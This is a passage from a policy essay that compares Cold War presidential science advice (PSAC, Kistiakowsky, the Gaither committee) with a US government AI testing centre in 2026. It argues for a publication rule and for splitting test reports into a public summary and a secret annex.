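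Kistiakowsky's change of mind about official channels is worth taking seriously because few people had used them so well. But he was writing for citizens who wanted to end the arms race, and most of them had no such access to give up. His own influence through those channels also depended on who was president. Eisenhower had sent him to Omaha with written orders, while Johnson barely answered his letters.

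### CAISSI in 2026

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has become less public, although none of its scientists has publicly dissented. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. PSAC had a similar budget in today's money but did not have to test anything. In April 2026 the centre's director lost the job within days of being hired. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has filled in since. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

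Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a story by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

The Associated Press reported two views of the change. Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that working closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. PSAC's history gives the second view some support, since the committee did much better after Eisenhower moved it to the White House. Both views could prove right if the centre gains influence over decisions but loses the freedom to say what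 it found.

The centre could work for the White House and still publish. UK AISI's directors write to the Prime Minister, and the institute also publishes test results. The Associated Press compares such testing to car safety, where government researchers crash cars and share the data with the public. People already use the AI models that CAISI tests, so they have a stronger claim to the results than the public had to Eisenhower's missile studies.

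A written rule on publication would help. *Political Control over Public Communications by Government Scientists* argues that without clear principles, governments decide case by case what their scientists can say publicly, and exert too much political control. CAISSI could commit to publishing every completed evaluation by a fixed date unless a named official explains in writing why not, so that Congress would know whom to ask.

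### A public summary and a secret annex

The bodies that now publish on AI handle secrets in different ways. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report have few secrets to keep, while METR has to let Anthropic redact some of what it learns. UK AISI chooses what to release. When it published its Zero Energy results, it disclosed the setup error and the lack of defenders so readers could judge how much to discount the results.

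A government adviser could split a report into a public summary and a secret annex. The Gaither committee's members wanted something like this in 1957. The appeals court in Soucie's case drew a similar line, holding that the government could withhold facts only if they were "inextricably intertwined" with policymaking. For an AI model, the summary would name the model, describe the tests and their limits, and give the results. The annex would contain working attack methods, details useful for making weapons, and genuine trade secrets. The adviser's private recommendation to the president could stay confidential for longer.

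The main danger is that officials would put whatever embarrassed them in the annex. In 1970 a Pentagon task force estimated that the government could cut classified scientific and technical information by as much as 90 percent. The Air Force's secret earthquake estimates in the test-ban talks show the harm such secrecy can do. Primack and von Hippel wanted an independent board to hear disputes over classification. Nixon's version was made up of the agencies that did the classifying, so it was not independent.

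A summary can also be too bland to be useful. Before PSAC took up pesticides, a National Research Council committee had reported on their effects on wildlife. It could publish nothing without unanimous approval from the subcommittee concerned, and some members had close ties to pesticide makers. The report gave two pages to wildlife losses from farm pest control. An AI panel should let members publish a dissent, and the people who did the work should write the summary so that no one in Magruder's position can do it for them.

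Splitting the report would not remove a president's fear of being contradicted, but having different people report the evidence and give the advice might help. A testing agency would publish its findings on a schedule set by law, and a personal adviser would tell the president privately what to do about them. The adviser could keep the president's trust while the evidence stayed public. If an official misdescribed the evidence to Congress, the testers could point to their published summary, and nobody would have to wait two years for a court.
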